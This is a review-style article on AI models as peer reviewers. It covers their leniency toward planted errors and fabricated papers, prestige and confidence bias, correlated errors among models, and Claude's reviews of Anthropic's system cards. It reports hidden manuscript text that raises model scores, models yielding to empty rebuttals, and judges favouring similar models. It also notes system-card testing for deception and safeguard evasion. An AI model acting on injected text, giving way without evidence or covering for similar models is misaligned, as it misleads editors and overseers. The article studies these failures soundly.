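A model may notice a flaw and still give the paper a high score. Nguyen and Bagci tested this with three recent models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, on 60 papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. In the text of each paper, they changed five results to contradict the rest of the paper. Scores fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For Haiku and Sonnet, the drop was smaller than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper.

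Nguyen and Bagci conclude that the models detect the wrong numbers but hardly lower the score. Their evidence of detection is that more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the numbers. But a review that summarises a paper's results will quote a wrong number even if the model hasn't detected the error, so the figure doesn't show how many errors the models detected. A small penalty may also be reasonable if five inconsistent numbers look like typos that the authors could easily fix.

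Nguyen and Bagci also tested a more extreme change, removing the experiments section and every table. Opus lowered its score by about 6 points, Sonnet by about 2.5 and Haiku not at all. Their main test was therefore inconclusive, because they had decided in advance to count a model only if removing the evidence lowered its score by at least 10 points. But the small drops also show that these scores depend little on whether a paper supports its claims. In a pilot, a model shown the original and altered papers side by side usually preferred the original, but a reviewer normally has no original to compare with.

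In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 fabricate papers, including their results, that were designed to look convincing. Three OpenAI models from 2025 reviewed them, using an acceptance threshold based on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. The models accepted up to 82.0% of the fabricated papers, depending on how GPT-5 had tried to make them persuasive.

Human reviewers might accept many of these papers too, since they can't usually see the raw data either. The models' scoring is harder to excuse, because they often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still scored it high enough for acceptance. Guo's test of Claude Opus 4.6 found a similar mismatch, with comments harsher than the scores. An editor should therefore read a model's objections even when its score is high.

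### Famous and obscure universities

Prestige bias is easy to test because researchers can change the university while keeping the paper the same. In *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini acted as editor and reviewer for ten articles from the journal *PNAS*. The team attached 40 invented names and four real universities to the articles, pairing Harvard and Stanford each with a less prestigious public university from the same state. With repeated runs and five prompts, the test produced 402,500 responses.

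The effects were small. Affiliation with a less prestigious university lowered quality scores by about 1.0% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. It also raised the share of reviews that recommended rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%, though the evidence was borderline. Women at the less prestigious universities faced an additional penalty, which remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of comparisons. Differences by gender or race alone were at most 0.3%.

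All ten articles had already passed peer review at a leading journal, so few were close to rejection. Prestige might matter more for borderline papers, as Howell and colleagues expect, but their test can't confirm this.

Wang and colleagues found much larger effects with GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5. They added one sentence to the models' instructions saying that the paper came from either a world-leading lab or a lesser-known institution. Mentioning a world-leading lab raised scores by 0.25 points on average, and mentioning a lesser-known institution lowered them by 0.72. The studies may differ partly because a sentence in the instructions is more prominent than a university listed under the title, and could reasonably be interpreted as information the model is supposed to use.

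Alharbi, by contrast, found no prestige effect. Qwen's average scores were 7.43 without author information, 7.44 with a famous university and 7.38 with an obscure one, and Pixtral's were just as stable. Alharbi's obscure universities were invented, so the models had no reputation to react to. Howell and colleagues also cite an audit of nine models that found a consistent preference for highly ranked institutions. Prestige bias seems common, but its size depends on the model and on how the information reaches it.

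Model reviewers' bias toward famous authors differs from sycophancy because the author isn't present to be pleased, and the bias hurts unknown authors at least as much as it helps famous ones. It is mostly a problem for venues that let reviewers see who wrote the paper.

### Confident wording

Reviewers can still see a paper's writing style when its authors' names are hidden. *Style over Substance?* also tested whether wording affects the scores that six models give. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each of the study's 504 ICLR papers twice, once in a more confident style and once in a more cautious one, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. All six models favoured the confident versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the confident version higher 1.3 times as often as the cautious one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 7 times as often. Sonnet would have accepted only the confident version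 for 21.0% of papers and only the cautious version for 2.8%.

Wang and colleagues found that model reviewers scored papers 0.39 points lower on average when the wording was made more cautious, but no higher when it was made bolder. The cautious versions were unusually hesitant, with 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals.

A lower score for a paper that says its method "may" improve accuracy could be reasonable, because that is a weaker claim than saying it does. But if the evidence is the same, the cautious wording may be more accurate. Scoring it lower would give authors who know that models review their papers a reason to remove honest caveats.

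The same experiment also compared papers rewritten in grammatically correct English with features typical of either native or non-native academic writing. More reassuringly, none of the six models showed a statistically significant preference for either style.

### Machine-written papers

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 human-written ICLR submissions with machine-written papers on the same topics. Two DeepSeek models proposed the ideas and wrote the papers from the human papers' keywords. They predicted the experimental results instead of running experiments, and the team capped the claimed improvements at those in the matching human papers. A revised version used three models from 2026 as reviewers, and all three preferred the machine-written papers.

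| Reviewer | Human papers accepted | Machine papers accepted | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 56% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 71% | 0.14 |

The preference changed scores only slightly on the ten-point scale, but it moved many papers across the acceptance cutoff of 6 because scores clustered near it. This is one way that rating compression makes other biases worse.

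The team asked people with graduate training in computer science to compare 15 pairs of papers blind, to check whether the machine-written papers deserved their scores. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the machine paper in 33.3%. But the team had chosen the 15 pairs in which the model had scored the machine paper furthest above the human one. The model was most likely to be wrong about those pairs, so the check can't show that people would prefer the human papers overall.

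The main comparison isn't fully controlled either, since two papers on the same topic still contain different science. A separate test comes closer to isolating the effect of the writing on scores. When a model polished 40% of the text in human-written papers without changing the reported results, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Some of that increase may be fair if the polishing made the papers clearer.

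Sharma and colleagues' study of real conferences found that extra leniency mostly went to weak papers, whoever wrote them. The two studies may reflect the same problem. The machine-written papers in LLM-REVal reported invented results in fluent prose, and a model that checks evidence poorly would overrate them even if it had no preference for machine writing.

The models could also be too harsh. Li, Gu and colleagues compared papers about the failures or risks of AI models, such as studies of unfairness, with papers that proposed new methods and had received the same human scores. All three models scored the papers about failures or risks 0.31 to 0.48 points lower.

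Text that authors hide in a manuscript can also change a model's verdict. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li and colleagues found that among papers a model had originally scored below 8, hidden text raised the scores of 76% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 9.5% with GPT-5.4.

### What reduces these problems

The easiest remedy is to ask the model to check the paper for errors. Alharbi added instructions to compare the abstract with the results and the text with the figures, which raised the share of planted errors the two models found from 12.1% to 22.2%. Similar instructions helped much less with detecting invented papers. When Jiang and colleagues asked models to look for signs of fabrication, the models' accuracy was barely better than chance.

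Splitting the review into stages also helps models find errors. The staged systems from AAAI and Google found about one and a half times as many as a single prompt did, but neither team tested whether its system would withdraw a correct objection if the author denied it.

Developers can also train a model on more critical reviews. Xi and colleagues mention one such model, OpenReviewer, which was trained to be less positive and closer to human reviewers, but they don't say how well this worked. A stricter model could help if the problem is leniency, but it might still give way to a confident author.

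To reduce prestige bias, Howell and colleagues recommend hiding the authors' names and universities. They consider this more reliable than telling a model to be fair, which other studies have found to have weak or unstable effects. Hiding authorship should also be easier with a model than with people, who often recognise a colleague's work. However, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers, apparently because earlier versions or news coverage were in its training data. It stopped recognising the papers only after the team changed their titles and abstracts. If a journal only deletes the names, the model may still know whose paper it is reading.

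Some errors can be caught without a reviewer's judgement. Nguyen and Bagci's automatic check recalculates each number from the raw data as soon as the writing model enters it. Without the check, an average of 3.08 planted errors remained in each revised paper, and with it none did. An audit by Claude Opus 5.5 at the end was nearly as effective, leaving an average of 0.12 errors per paper, but it also led the writing model to change 14 numbers that the original calculations supported. The automatic check works only if the raw data are available, and it can't detect invented data or a correct calculation of the wrong quantity.

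No one has yet measured how well any remedy keeps model reviewers from yielding to authors' rebuttals. One option is to tell the model to raise its score only if the rebuttal contains new evidence, and to quote that evidence. A venue could also save the model's review before the rebuttal and have a person decide whether the author has answered the criticism. Researchers could test both with the experiment Wang and colleagues designed, if they add a group of papers that the model scores again without seeing a rebuttal.

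## Whether a model's review counts as independent

Venues ask several people to review a paper so that each can catch some of the others' mistakes. This works only if their mistakes are largely unrelated, and even completely honest reviewers can all miss the same flaw. A model's review may not be independent of the authors if they used the same model to write or check the paper, or of the other reviewers if they consulted it too. If a person signs the model's review, they may have added little judgement of their own.

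Conflict-of-interest checks don't detect when authors and reviewers rely on the same model. They typically exclude reviewers who have recently worked with the authors, share an employer with them or stand to gain from the decision. A model has no co-authors or competing grant application, so it passes unless the paper is about its developer's products or a rival's. But suppose the authors ask a chatbot to check their main proof, and it misses a gap. One reviewer asks the same chatbot to explain the proof. Another has it list the paper's weaknesses and submits the list under their own name. The chatbot misses the gap each time, and the editor receives two apparently independent reviews that found nothing wrong with the proof.

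### Authors who used the same model

When authors check a paper with a model and fix what it finds, the remaining flaws are mostly ones the model misses. AAAI's staged system found about 64% of planted flaws. If authors ran it on papers containing 100 such flaws and fixed everything it found, about 36 would remain. A different reviewer of equal skill, whose misses were unrelated to the system's, would find about 23 of them (36 × 0.64). The same system, run again, would find none if it missed the same flaws every time. Its output varies between runs, so it would probably find a few, but authors and reviewers would still learn much less from the second check than from the first.

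Using a different model for the review adds less independence than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they had erred at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

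Kim, Garg and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, marking other models' answers by comparing them with the judge's own. When a judge had made the same mistake as another model, it marked the wrong answer as correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A model that reviews machine-written work could likewise miss an error because it makes the same one, even if it doesn't recognise the author and has no tendency to flatter.

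Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the team measured only the agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Nine judges then marked free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the team adjusted for how accurate those models were. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

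Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. These models are now old, but the trend suggests that newer ones may be no more independent.

Authors can also use a model's review to prepare for the next one. In an experiment in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a model rewrote papers using each paper's source file and an AI review of it. Scores from AI reviewers rose by 0.45 points on average, although nobody had done any new research. The rewritten papers also became more similar to each other. No conference rule currently prevents this kind of rewriting, because authors are allowed to use a model to improve their writing.

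### The Nature-family study

Kim, Yoon and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of human and model criticisms, using 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences. All had appeared in *Nature* or its sister journals, 73 of them in *Nature Communications*. The journals had published the original human reviews, and the pre-review manuscripts were available, so models could review the same versions the human reviewers had.

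The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each could open a paper's supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web. The team blocked the publishers' sites so that the models couldn't find the published paper or its reviews. Each could raise at most five criticisms per paper and had to support them with quotations.

The team split the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms. Over 469 hours, 45 scientists from matching fields judged whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of each correct criticism from 0 to 2 and, if it had at least some significance, judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer for each paper.

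| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Top marks on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The models made more mistakes than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more important. GPT-5.2 scored higher than that reviewer on the combined measure by a statistically significant margin, while the other two models scored about the same as the reviewer.

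The combined measure probably favours the models. Human reviewers could raise any number of criticisms and averaged 8.8, so a reviewer who made five excellent points and also pointed out a few typos would get a lower percentage than one who stopped at five. The top-rated humans' criticisms earned top marks 544 times, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2's. The scientists were also less sure about significance than about correctness. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

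About 26% of the models' criticisms matched nothing in any human review. These were correct about as often as the others (82% compared with 84%), though somewhat less likely to be highly significant. About 48% of the unmatched criticisms got top marks on all three measures, so roughly one in eight of the models' criticisms (0.26 × 0.48) was both new and good. With about four criticisms per review, a model would add about one of these for every two papers.

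### What the models got wrong

The scientists also wrote comments, from which the team identified 16 recurring weaknesses. Five of them account for 189 of the 260 comments about weaknesses:

- ignorance of what is normal in the field (54 comments)
- demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope (46)
- claims that something was missing when the paper contained it (37)
- repetition of the other models' points (28)
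- vague or long-winded criticism that did not end in a clear request (24)

In one case, GPT-5.2 wrote that a particle physics paper didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The scientist who assessed this comment agreed that the details were absent but called it irrelevant, because CERN keeps them internally and does not expect authors to release them. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-pollution study failed to correct a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction over several lines and gave an equation for it. Kim, Yoon and colleagues suggest that models lose such details when they summarise long material to fit their memory limits.

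The comments on strengths mostly praised models for laborious checks. Models found statistical errors, contradictions between sections and mismatches between a paper and its code. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had read the code behind a physics paper, and said they don't regularly do this themselves because it takes so long.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues conclude that current models complement human reviewers but cannot replace them. The three models they tested are about a year old, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. The argument against a panel made up only of models also depends on how much the models repeat each other.

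### How much reviewers repeat each other

The study's best-known result is a 21% overlap between two models' criticisms, compared with about 3% between two humans'. Each figure is the percentage of possible pairs of criticisms that match, so it depends on how many criticisms each reviewer makes. Two humans who each raise nine points produce 81 possible pairs, and if two of those pairs match, the overlap is 2.5%. Two models that each raise four points produce only 16 pairs, so two matches give an overlap of 12.5%. The models wrote shorter lists, which explains part of the gap.

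A fairer measure is the share of criticisms that at least one other reviewer on the panel also raised. Kim, Yoon and colleagues simulated panels for the 53 papers that had three human and three model reviews. Their averages imply a share of about 55% for three humans and 76% for three models. The models still repeated each other more, but the model share is only about 1.4 times the human share, compared with seven times for the earlier figures of 3% and 21%.

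| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Raised by only one reviewer | Raised by only one reviewer, with top marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one model | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| One human, two models | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Three models | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

Replacing one human with a model did not reduce the number of good criticisms that only one reviewer raised, and it left authors with fewer poor criticisms to read. Replacing all three humans halved that number. But this count understates how useful the all-model panel was, because it leaves out any good point that two reviewers made, even though the authors still benefit from it. The limit of five criticisms also reduced how many good points the models could raise. When the team later let GPT-5.4 raise up to 15, the share of good human criticisms that it also found rose from 27% to 42%.

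The human reviews in this study accompanied papers published between 2020 and 2025, so many of the reviewers probably worked without a chatbot. A model may add less to a panel whose human members have already consulted one. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, looked for signs of this in real reviews, using a model to extract each problem that a reviewer raised and match it with the problems in other reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is

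overlap = problems raised in both / problems in the shorter list

At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviews were about the same length in both years, but a third review added 5.46 new problems on average, down from 6.12. Overlap also rose at ICML, NeurIPS and some journals. For comparison, Gusev cites a 1990 study by Fiske and Fogg in which two reviewers of the same paper usually had no criticism in common.

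Reviewers' use of models may be one cause of the overlap between reviews. For ICLR 2026 and 2027, two reviews that an AI-text detector had flagged overlapped by 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. The similar wording of AI text explains little of this difference. When a model polished or rewrote old human reviews without changing their substance, measured overlap rose by less than one point.

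However, overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have taken ideas from a model and written them up themselves, which a detector can't pick up. The papers may also have had more obvious faults. Gusev doesn't claim that models caused the increase. The matching was also done using a model, and its errors could affect the totals.

AI reviewers' scores can agree more with each other than with human scores. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of two AI reviewers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. The AI reviews also repeated stock questions. Some version of "how does the method handle" appeared in 21.7% of the reviews from one AI reviewer built on Claude.

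Some of the similarity comes from shared priorities. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li and colleagues grouped the weaknesses listed in 12 models' reviews by topic. Nearly all the models criticised clarity less often than human reviewers did, and many criticised reproducibility more often. For GPT-5-mini, the share of criticisms about clarity was 20 percentage points below the human share. Adding more models to a panel wouldn't correct a bias that all of them have. It might make the bias look like a consensus, for instance if the particle physicists received requests for more data from three models.

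The design of the system also affects how varied its reviews are. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a reviewer built from several cooperating agents that search the literature and question the paper. The system's repeated reviews scored 0.31 on a measure of diversity, compared with 0.43 for human committees and 0.02 or less for models trained specifically to write reviews. Diversity is useful only if the extra points are sound, though *ScholarPeer* reports that its varied reviews were also of high quality.

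Training could make the problem worse if developers use recent reviews as examples, since many of those are partly machine-written. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), models trained on AI reviews gave ratings in a narrower range and wrote more similar reviews of the same paper. The experiment covered only two rounds of training and one model family, so it shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

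### How many reviewers a panel is worth

Statisticians have a standard formula for how much independent information a group of opinions contains. Suppose that each of n reviewers scores a paper with the same typical error, and that any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of r. If r is 0, their errors are unrelated and tend to cancel out. If r is 1, everyone makes the same error and the average is no better than a single score. In general, if the variance of one reviewer's error is s², then

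variance of the average error = (s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

An average of m independent reviewers would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For five reviewers with r = 0.2, the effective number is 5/1.8, or about 2.8. With r = 0.6, it is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more reviewers can never raise the effective number above 1/r, which is 5 when r = 0.2 and about 1.7 when r = 0.6.

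Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Human panels did better, with ten people equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, though this is a rough estimate.

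Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models by asking them which of two responses to a prompt was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were therefore worth

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

independent models. Using different companies' models made almost no difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 between three of Google's own models. Kohli found the same pattern, and the most similar pair in that study was a Claude model and a Gemini model. A venue that commissions reviews from three companies shouldn't assume that it has three independent opinions.

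Strong and weak models shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. Reviewers need to be accurate as well as different, but the formula measures only how much their errors differ because it assumes that all reviewers are equally accurate.

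The overlap between reviews can't be used as r in the formula, because it measures shared comments rather than shared errors. If two reviewers both spot a real flaw, their comments overlap although neither has made an error. If both miss the flaw and complain about different trivial matters, their comments don't overlap, but they have made the same serious mistake. The 21% overlap between models in the Nature-family study therefore doesn't mean that r is 0.21.

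The correlations measured by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues don't transfer directly to peer review. Their tasks were short and had an accepted answer, while a review of a full paper involves dozens of judgements. To estimate the correlation between reviewers, researchers could plant flaws in papers and record which ones each reviewer missed. They would need a separate estimate for false objections, since reviewers who miss different flaws might still all misunderstand the same passage. Without these estimates, a decision-maker who hears the same objection from several models can't calculate exactly how much less weight to give it than if the reviewers were independent.

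### What a model can add

Unlike a model, human reviewers have personal interests and get tired. A reviewer may want to delay a rival's paper. A junior researcher may go easy on a professor who could guess their identity and later judge their grant application. Someone reviewing their sixth paper late at night may skip the appendix. Biswas and colleagues report that respondents at AAAI-26 valued the AI review as an impartial safeguard against inconsistent human reviewing and some forms of malicious activity.

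Human reviewers also share blind spots. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. People who trained in the same field may accept the same weak statistical practice because everyone uses it. If a model lacks information about the field's customs, its review will include some irrelevant demands, as with the CERN data, but it may also flag a custom that deserves questioning.

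These are good reasons to expect a model's errors to differ from a person's, and the Nature-family study supports this. When a model's criticisms were paired with a human's, about 5% of the pairs overlapped, close to the 3% for two humans. One model found 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as another human did (26%). So a single model was much like one more human reviewer, with the advantage that it was more likely to read the code.

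Models can be biased even though they lack human motives. In controlled tests, they favoured famous institutions and raised their scores after empty rebuttals. They don't get tired, but they lose track of long documents, which can affect a review the way fatigue does.

The advantage also shrinks as more people use it. Suppose the errors of three models are correlated at r = 0.56, as in Hossain and colleagues' test. A fourth similar model would raise the effective number from 1.41 to 1.49. If an editor instead added an equally accurate person whose errors correlated at 0.1 with each model's, the effective number would rise to about 2.0. By the same reasoning, the first model adds a lot to a panel of people who have worked without one, but much less if they have already asked a similar model what is wrong with the paper.

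### The person who signs

When a person signs an AI-assisted review, an editor may assume that a human expert has confirmed the model's criticisms. This is true if the reviewer checked each criticism against the paper and was willing to reject any that were wrong. If the reviewer only read through the list and found it plausible, the signature makes someone responsible for the review but adds little new evidence that the criticisms are correct.

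Even a careful reviewer can lose independence by reading the model's review first. People who see an initial judgement tend to stay close to it, even when they try to make up their own minds, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who starts from a model's list of five weaknesses will probably spend most of their time checking those five. They may reject two and feel that they have been critical, but they are less likely to notice a sixth that the model missed. A suggested score can have a similar effect if the reviewer asks whether a 6 seems fair instead of working out a score from scratch.

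A simple model shows what this does to a panel. Suppose that each reviewer's final score mixes their own view with the view of the same AI model:

final score = (1 − w) × own view + w × model's view

Here w is how strongly the reviewer leans on the model. If the model is as accurate as one person and everyone's original errors are unrelated, the correlation between two reviewers' final errors is

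r = w² / ((1 − w)² + w²)

With w = 0.5, r is also 0.5. Each reviewer becomes more accurate, because averaging two unrelated opinions halves the variance of the error. But three such reviewers are worth only 1.5 equally accurate independent ones, so the panel's average score is exactly as accurate as if nobody had used the model. If the three people had instead worked alone and the editor had added the model's score as a fourth opinion, the variance of the average's error would have fallen by a quarter.

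Reviewers could therefore truthfully report that a model improved their reviews even if the panel as a whole gained nothing. Anchoring would also be hard to see in average scores, which barely differed between the two rules in the ICML trial. Anchoring would pull reviewers' scores closer together, but it would change the average only if the model's scores tended to be higher or lower than theirs.

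There is little direct evidence of anchoring in peer review. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite studies from other fields in which AI assistance biased people's judgements or led them to rely on it too much, and others in which it improved their decisions. They say these effects are not well understood in peer review.

*What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) found that reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted comments that challenged their evaluation of the submission. They were getting feedback on their own reviews, so they already had an opinion to defend, unlike someone who reads the model's verdict before the submission.

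The order in which a reviewer works therefore matters. Under AAAI's 2027 rule, reviewers see the AI review only after they have submitted their own. They can still benefit from the model's extra findings, and there is a record of what they thought without it. An area chair can then see whether two reviewers raised an objection separately or both added it after reading the same AI review. This record is reliable only if reviewers don't ask a chatbot about the paper first, which AAAI can't prevent.

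## Model-written criticism in AI safety review

Reviewers in AI safety read research papers and AI developers' assessments of the dangers of their own models. Journals and conferences review the papers much as they would in any other field. Developers publish their assessments in system cards, which accompany new models, and in risk reports, which cover all of a company's models together. A careless review of a paper may mislead its readers, but mistakes in reviewing a developer's assessment could help a dangerous model reach the public, and there is no independent editor to catch them.

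### The Alignment journal's plans

The Alignment journal is a planned venue for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Its organisers expect that most authors and reviewers already use models heavily, and would rather adjust incentives than restrict the tools. Under their tentative policy, everyone involved in a review may use AI freely but is responsible for every claim they make. Passing on a model's error is as serious as repeating a false claim heard from a colleague. When reviewers submit a report, they must also tick a box about their AI use, and their answer is visible to everyone in the review discussion.

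More people see this disclosure than the one ICMJE recommends, which goes only to the journal, and it takes far less work than ICLR's transcripts. But an editor can't learn from a ticked box which objections came from a model or how the reviewer checked them. The organisers plan to rely on reputation and track record to discourage careless use. That could work in a small field where editors know most of the reviewers, but it will work less well for the newcomers from neighbouring fields whom the journal hopes to attract.

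The journal will also buy AI reports on papers from a specialist service, at about $30 each, if reviewers find them useful. Reviewers would see the AI report only after filing their own, as at AAAI in 2027, so that they don't anchor on it. The organisers accept that this may waste time when the AI report raises something a reviewer would have wanted to address. They are also unsure whether such services are better than a good prompt to a leading model, and know of no independent, systematic comparison.

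A model could have more power before review begins. The organisers are working on a system that looks for serious problems an editor can quickly confirm, such as a mathematical mistake in a particular paragraph. At first it would only inform the editor. If it proves accurate, it might later return papers to their authors automatically. Authors could resubmit after affirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any valid problems, so they would have the last word at that stage.

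An alignment journal has particular reasons to be careful with AI-written reviews. Li, Gu and colleagues found that model reviewers can undervalue papers about the failures or risks of AI, and many alignment papers are about those subjects. The field also has few settled conventions about method, so a model that applies the usual standards of machine learning may object to choices that alignment researchers have good reason to make.

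### Claude's reviews of Anthropic's assessments

At least five of Anthropic's 2026 system cards include a review in which one Claude model comments on the company's assessment of another. The reviews cover only the alignment section, which examines behavior such as deceiving users, cheating on tasks or evading safeguards.

The procedure has changed little between cards. For the *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the section and access to many internal Slack channels, including the vast majority of the staff's discussion of the assessment. Mythos 5 could also direct other AI agents to look into particular points.

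Anthropic asked the model to compare the draft with the internal discussions and judge whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out major concerns. It also asked for a short, publishable summary of the model's opinion. The summary had to avoid revealing commercially sensitive information, drawing undue attention to ways of misusing the model, or making claims Anthropic couldn't support.

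Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 used the same reviewer and prompt. An older model, Mythos Preview, reviewed the earlier cards on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. It also reviewed the card for Opus 4.7, according to the website allthings.how.

| Models assessed | Reviewer | Main reservations | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | Time pressure, open questions about whether the model knew it was being tested, thin evidence from internal use | Broadly agreed |
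| Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | No test of whether the model games its training | Agreed that it would ideally have better measurements |
| Sonnet 5 | Mythos Preview | Incomplete account of the model's shortcuts around approval and of its regressions | Reviewed the points, according to the published review |
| Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Nothing on how the model manages other AI agents, too little on confident claims it later retracted | Revised the draft and planned new tests |
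| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Two observations covered only in aggregate, some known gaps in testing left out | Agreed with the broad conclusions and explained the omissions |

The last four reviews were all favourable. For example, Mythos 5 called the draft on the 5.1 models "an accurate and unusually candid summary", and Mythos Preview found no false statements in the draft on Opus 4.8. The drafts may well have deserved this, but readers can't tell from the verdicts alone, because a lenient reviewer would have written much the same.

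Anthropic could test Claude as a reviewer by removing or softening a serious finding in a draft and checking whether its review identifies the problem. None of the published accounts of these reviews mentions such a test.

### How much of the review readers see

Readers see the summary that Anthropic requested for publication, which may not include everything the reviewer wrote to the staff. Anthropic introduces each text as the model's "suggested" report or review but doesn't state whether anyone edited it.

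The Sonnet 5 review is a revision that Mythos Preview wrote after a brief conversation with a person about what the section should cover. Anthropic disclosed this and described two concerns from the original review. One was that the section omitted two regressions in how Sonnet 5 responds to suicidal users, which Anthropic considered outside the section's scope. The other was that it included too little about the model leaking confidential information. Mythos Preview dropped that concern after investigating further and concluding that such leaks had not become more common overall.

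A reviewer should withdraw an objection when new evidence refutes it. Changing a review after talking to the author is riskier, because models often give way to authors who offer no evidence. Anthropic's description shows which concerns Mythos Preview dropped, but readers would need the original review and the conversation to judge whether it had good reason to drop them.

Mythos 5 wrote the Opus 5 review in Anthropic's voice, and the last sentence says that the company made revisions in response. The model could not have known this when it reviewed the draft. It may have written the sentence in advance for Anthropic to use, or someone may have added it later.

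Anthropic discloses more than journals ask of their reviewers. It names the reviewer, prints the prompt, describes what the reviewer could access and publishes criticisms it doesn't accept. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a comparable review of their own safety assessments. They may use models to criticise drafts internally, but outsiders can't know how often they do so or what criticisms the models produce.

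### What the reviews can change

Anthropic has called the reviews an "experimental source of additional assurance" about whether the assessment is accurate and complete, but does not describe any rule under which an unfavourable review would delay a release. The reviewer also sees the draft after most of the testing, so it can improve the wording more easily than the evidence.

A model's criticism can still affect later work. In July 2026, Mythos 5 recommended that Anthropic acknowledge in the Opus 5 card how little the automated tests covered models working with other AI agents. Internal reports had suggested that Opus 5 could pass on those agents' claims without verifying them. Anthropic promised to study multi-agent settings in future. Less than six weeks later, in the card for the 5.1 models, it acknowledged that its coverage of these settings was still "relatively thin".

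Anthropic answered the reservations about the 5.1 card one by one, much as a paper's authors answer a reviewer. It said that it needed permission from third parties to describe the two observations missing from the card, and that it considered neither as worrying as a related incident it did report. It said that the testing gaps left out of the card mainly involved behaviour too rare to measure well with any feasible number of tests. Anthropic itself decides whether these answers are good enough, a decision that a journal would leave to an editor.

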